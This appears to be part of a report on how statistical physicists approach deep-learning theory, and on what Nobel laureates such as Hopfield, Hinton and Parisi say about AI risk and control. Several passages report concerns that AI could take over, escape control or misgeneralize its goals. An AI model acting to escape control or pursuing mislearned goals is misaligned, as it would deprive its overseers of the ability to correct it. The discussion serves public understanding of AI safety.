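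The practical reasons have more evidence behind them. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with its width. Theorists found a different scaling that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can choose it on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues say that theory "could" or "might" help with safety, but they give no comparable success there.

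They also acknowledge that their theory is far from some safety questions. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from a model's goals. That makes it distant from problems such as goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal.

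### The stated motives compared

The table compares these documents. Its last column covers the main text without references, except that it covers only Zdeborová's answers in the interview and only the stated goals and lists of open questions in the review by Gabrié and colleagues. Technical uses of a word, such as the "implicit bias" of an algorithm or the "alignment" of data with a task, do not count. A subject counts as a motive if the writer gives it as a reason for the research or makes it a central question. Otherwise, it counts as a passing mention.

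| Document | Questions ranked first | Reason given | Safety, alignment, robustness, bias or emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zdeborová, talk, 2019 | Breiman's three questions | To understand why deep learning works | None |
| Zdeborová, comment, 2020 | Breiman's three questions; how architecture, algorithm and data interact | To understand deep learning with the methods of physics | None by name; passing mention of differing training and test data |
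| Gabrié and colleagues, 2023 | Why training finds good minima; what depth adds | To explain the success of very large networks | None |
| *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, 2023 | How to model structured data; how layers build up information | To justify predictions and control the worst case | Emergence (physics) and worst-case behavior: motives; unfamiliar inputs: passing mention |
| Quanta Magazine, interview, 2024 | When learning is easy or hard | To find a "thermodynamics" of machine learning | Emergence (language models): motive |
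| Loureiro, lectures, 2026 | Hardness, very large networks, feature learning | To apply physics to problems in high dimension | None |
| Simon and colleagues, 2026 | Ten open directions, including solvable deep models, natural data and scaling laws | Scientific, practical and safety-related | Safety: motive |

Zdeborová's 2020 comment is a borderline case. She lists questions that users of machine learning ask, including how to estimate the errors that arise when training and test data come from different sources, and she urges physicists to help answer them. But she doesn't return to the question about different sources. When she describes the data a theory must cover, she says that a network learns a function only on inputs of the same type as those in its training set.

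Three of the six European entries come from Zdeborová, so the table reflects her views more than those of the groups as a whole. The documents' purposes also differed: Simon and colleagues wanted to persuade several audiences, including safety researchers, whereas Loureiro was teaching a method at a physics workshop. The contrast between the documents is therefore weak evidence of a difference between Europe and the United States. Still, the European texts are consistent with the ERC grant abstracts, in which safety appears at most as a possible benefit.

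### Does basic theory serve safety without naming it?

Basic research often proves useful for problems the researchers did not have in mind. Parisi's solution concerned magnets, and within a decade physicists were using it to calculate the capacity of neural networks. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that once scientists knew matter consists of atoms, they could ask better practical questions in almost every field. A researcher who had to justify each calculation by its use for safety might never find the right concepts.

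Some of the program's results already bear on safety, although the researchers had other motives. The theory of memorization in diffusion models can help engineers keep these models from reproducing training images. Work on the order in which linear networks learn shows that they learn a misleading feature before the intended one if the misleading feature is more strongly correlated with the output. In 2026, researchers also applied spin-glass models to failures of the safeguards on language models.

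However, which details a theorist can leave out of a model depends on what the theorist wants to explain. The Ising model, for example, is useful for predicting magnetization but not for predicting where a particular magnet will crack. A theorist who wants to explain the average error on familiar inputs can leave out everything that doesn't affect this average, including rare dangerous requests and any difference between two goals that lead to the same behavior in training. These details can't be recovered later from the order parameters, because the model never contained them.

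The two students that learned different functions from the same MNIST digits illustrate the difference. Zdeborová used the observation to test a model of data. Someone worried about misgeneralization could have used the same experiment to ask on which inputs the students disagree and whether either learned what its designers wanted.

Members of these groups have studied biased data and spurious correlations, although none of the six European documents ranks either among its main questions. But in those cases the researchers named the problem themselves and built a model that included it.

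Simon and colleagues name safety as a reason for the research, but none of the ten open directions they list is a safety question, although a precise definition of learned features would help interpretability. Typical-case methods do not rule out a solvable model of goal misgeneralization, but none of the seven documents lists one among its goals or open questions.

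## 2021 to 2026: two Nobel Prizes and what the physicists say about AI

Physicists write grant summaries, reviews and lectures for other scientists, but the Nobel Prizes in Physics of 2021 and 2024 gave some of them a much wider audience. In speeches and interviews, they have discussed dangers that hardly appear in their papers. They often speak of "control", but do not always mean the same thing by it.

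### What the two prizes rewarded

Parisi received half of the 2021 prize for discovering "the interplay of disorder and fluctuations in physical systems". The climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann shared the other half. Machine learning played only a small part in the justification. *Physics for climate and other complex phenomena* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release on the award, lists it last among four fields outside physics that benefit from Parisi's discoveries. Andrea Cavagna, who studies complex systems at Italy's National Research Council, told the American Physical Society that other researchers had immediately applied the spin-glass solution to many other systems.

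Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". At the announcement, Ellen Moons, chair of the Nobel Committee for Physics, said that both had used concepts from statistical physics to design their networks (Physics World, *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, 2024).

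Hopfield's part was his associative memory of 1982. Hinton's was the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others from 1983 to 1985. Its updates are partly random, as in a magnet at temperature $T$, so a state with energy $E$ occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Some of its neurons represent the data, and others are hidden. Training changes the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ in proportion to

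$$\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle s_is_j\rangle_{\text{free}} .$$

The first average is over states in which the visible neurons are set to training examples, and the second is over states of the machine running freely. Training stops changing the connections when the two averages agree. The machine can then generate new examples. Each training step requires two slow simulations, so the original version had little practical use.

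The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* also gives the spin-glass theorists some credit. According to the committee, Hopfield's model became more popular once it was clear that spin-glass methods could explain properties such as its storage capacity. The committee cites Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, and the 1987 book by Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro.

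### Did modern AI need this physics?

According to a 2025 article in Europhysics News, the magazine of the European Physical Society, today's AI would not exist without Hopfield's and Hinton's contributions. The Nobel committee's history doesn't establish this. It describes a second line of research on feedforward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight affects the error, could train such networks with hidden layers. Other researchers had already used the method on related problems. From the mid-1990s, American banks used networks trained this way to read handwritten digits on checks.

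Boltzmann machines became important again in the 2000s, when many researchers thought that densely connected deep networks were impossible to train. Hinton first trained each layer separately, as a restricted Boltzmann machine, and then adjusted the whole network with backpropagation. Other methods later replaced the first stage and performed equally well. The physics-based model therefore helped deep learning through a difficult period, but modern networks don't need it. Nobody can know how long the field would have taken without it. Hinton's contribution to deep learning is also easier to defend than that of statistical physics, because he worked on backpropagation too.

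Mézard makes a more modest claim in his own Europhysics News article. He writes that the two lines of research influenced each other and that the recent successes of multilayer networks have "deep conceptual links" to the physics of the 1980s. He compares the effect of neural networks on science to that of computer simulation.

In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy says the connection with physics weakened as feedforward networks developed. Zdeborová told the magazine, "We need the way of thinking we have in physics to study machine learning." Her argument is about explaining AI and does not depend on whether physicists were needed to invent it. Parisi welcomed the prize's broader scope and wanted it to keep expanding into "more regions of physics knowledge".

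### The warnings of October 2024

Both new laureates used their first public appearances to warn about AI. Hopfield, then 91, spoke by video link to a gathering at Princeton. According to an AFP report in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create*, he said that as a physicist he was "very unnerved by something which has no control". He said he did not understand the technology well enough to know its limits, and called understanding an essential need of the field.

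His reason came from the physics of collective behavior. Someone who knows how each part of a system behaves may still not know what happens when the parts all interact, or whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". His example was ice-nine, a fictional crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Its inventor means it to help soldiers cope with mud, but it freezes the world's oceans.

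The unwanted stable states in Hopfield's own network, which mix several stored patterns, are a harmless example. Physicists could find these states because they knew the rule and had chosen the patterns. They don't have as complete a description of a large language model. The example therefore supports Hopfield's call for understanding, but it doesn't show that current theory can provide it.

Hinton worried about control in a different sense. He pointed out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and wondered whether AI would take over once it became smarter than people. He wanted many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety, and governments to make large companies provide the computing power. In another interview that day, in This is Beirut's *Nobel Prize in Physics*, he said that despite this worry, he would do the same work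 again in the same circumstances.

Hopfield's argument uses statistical physics, while Hinton's argument from intelligence does not. Hopfield's implies that researchers should look for unexpected behavior, but it gives no indication of how likely a catastrophe is.

### How European physicists passed on the warnings

Cocco and Monasson wrote a portrait of the two laureates, ENS's *Prix Nobel de physique 2024*. They explain that Hopfield learned about the physics of disordered systems partly from conversations with Philip Anderson, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977, and note that Parisi's prize was for the same subject. They say in their opening paragraph that both laureates had warned of AI's potential dangers and of the need to understand them better, and later mention that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI's commercial use. Most of the text is about the science,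 and Cocco and Monasson do not say whether they agree with the warnings.

When Mézard writes that statistical physics has helped to "understand and control" the collective behavior of artificial neurons, he means that people can use it to build devices that process information. His article does not discuss the dangers of AI.

The European Physical Society discussed AI's social effects in a Europhysics News editorial, *The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2025). The editorial warns that people may lose control by delegating decisions to machines, and gives the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an example. It also expects AI to affect an enormous number of jobs, calls the technology an "energy glutton", and asks whether a machine can really invent anything. It says that some control is necessary but hard to put into practice, and doesn't propose specific rules.

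### Parisi's case for public research

In these texts, Parisi goes further into politics than his colleagues. A meeting at the Vatican in September 2025 led to an appeal for fraternity in the age of AI, which calls for peaceful coexistence and shared responsibility. Parisi could not attend in person, but he endorsed the appeal in an appendix to his 2026 book *Le simmetrie nascoste* ("The Hidden Symmetries"), according to Il Bo Live's *L'intelligenza artificiale, Giorgio Parisi e la rottura della simmetria*.

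The last two chapters of the book are about AI. Large language models sometimes give false answers because their training makes them answer even when they have no reliable basis. Parisi treats this as a technical problem that engineers can probably reduce or solve. He sees no solution yet for several other problems, including a shortage of good new human writing to train on, unemployment, the use of chatbots for psychological advice, and monopoly.

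His main proposal is strong public research. He argues that science advances because researchers share what they know, whereas companies tend to keep their progress to themselves. He applies the same argument to weapons, and expects international agreements to become easier if less of AI is an industrial or military secret. He also says autonomous weapons should at least have specific people responsible for them, within existing structures of command and control.

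In June 2026, Parisi told a seminar of Italy's Democratic Party that he wanted to talk about who controls the machines rather than how they work, the news agency AGI reported. He could not say whether machines would be more intelligent than people in ten years, and was more worried about the present. A handful of companies, most of them American, control the computing power and the models, which in his view also gives them power over information, markets and working conditions. He called the European Union's AI Act "totally insufficient" and argued that companies should give back part of what they earn from data that belong to everyone.

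He gave an example of the danger to information in an interview with the newspaper il Giornale the same month. People now ask AI for recipes, he said, so recipe websites in the United States are losing visitors and disappearing. If they all close, AI systems will have only one another's output to learn from, and whoever owns the systems will have "absolute control" of information. He thought this would be harmful whether there was one owner or several.

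In the same interview, he proposed a large public center at the European level. Only the owners and employees of AI companies know in detail how their systems work and can judge how dangerous those systems are. A public center with enough money and staff could study such systems closely and discuss them with other scientists.

The proposal would solve only part of the problem Parisi describes. A public center could build advanced models and publish everything about them, and governments could get advice from experts outside the industry. But the center would not automatically learn what companies keep secret about their models. Governments would also need the power to inspect the companies or make them disclose information. Parisi's history is also a little too simple. He says universities and public institutions did AI research until ten years ago, but Hinton had already joined Google in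 2013.

### What Parisi means by control

In the *il Giornale* interview, Parisi also mentioned the danger of losing control. He said that the AI company Anthropic had just called for a worldwide pause because of this danger, and asked how people could keep AI from becoming "something that slips out of our hands". When the interviewer asked what he had in mind, he gave the recipe example. He was thinking of the technology's effects on society, and did not describe a model that resists its operators.

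On September 15, he told the news agency ANSA that it seemed possible to rule out the danger of AI models evolving "without control", according to Battifoglia in *Parisi, sull'IA più che mai necessaria una ricerca pubblica*. Battifoglia takes this to mean that Parisi is not afraid of models becoming autonomous. The article gives no argument for his view, and then covers his worries about jobs, education, the media and monopoly.

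His example from education was mathematics. He referred to an AI model's reported solution of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions, and asked how mathematicians would learn their profession if AI had solved all the easy problems. In June he had credited this concern to the mathematician Michel Talagrand. Students work through easy problems before they try hard ones, and without that practice they may never learn to do what AI still cannot.

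A month later, on October 14, Parisi sounded more worried. In Turin to receive an honorary degree, he told reporters that people need to know exactly what is happening inside AI companies. He said large public investments in Europe would help to predict what could happen, which is impossible now. An ANSA report in l'Adige quotes him as saying that if research could not return to public hands, "then I would be worried". He added that legislators need to know how AI works to write good laws, and that they cannot rely on consultants from private companies for that knowledge.

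He also said that a slowdown in AI development would achieve nothing unless it were worldwide, and that the trade war between the United States and China would make that difficult. He did not call for a slowdown.

The local news site TorinOggi put "We risk losing control" in quotation marks in a subheading, but the words do not appear in the answers it quotes from him. When he speaks of control there, he means public control of research. The risk he names is a drastic cut in working hours in some professions without proper protection for workers.

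The September and October statements are therefore about different things, and Parisi may consistently hold both, but they are hard to reconcile completely. If outsiders cannot know what companies are doing or predict what will happen, they have little basis for ruling out that a model could escape control. Parisi might answer that he knows enough about how these models work in general, but he does not make that argument in either report.

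### Public statements and research

Parisi's views on monopoly and jobs do not follow from his theory of spin glasses, and a theory of how networks learn from data does not determine who should own the networks. In a scientific article, Parisi (2023) lists neural networks last among the related topics he will mention only briefly, after random lasers and granular matter.

Mézard and Parisi gave the inaugural lecture *When Physics Meets AI* at Bocconi University on September 25, apparently in 2025. Mézard asked whether concepts from physics could provide a theory of AI. The university quotes him as saying that AI is a collective phenomenon, and that understanding how its emergent properties arise is crucial "both for advancing science and for governing technology". This resembles Hopfield's argument, but Mézard does not name a danger or explain how a theory would help governments. He also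 hopes that research on artificial networks will help explain how the brain solves problems.

In July 2026, younger researchers in Trieste presented their theory of the best performance a network can achieve in ICTP's *How AI Learns*. Rudy Skerk, a doctoral student at SISSA, said the team now wants to find out whether the training algorithms used in practice can reach that performance. He expects the answer to help people train AI models "faster and at lower cost".
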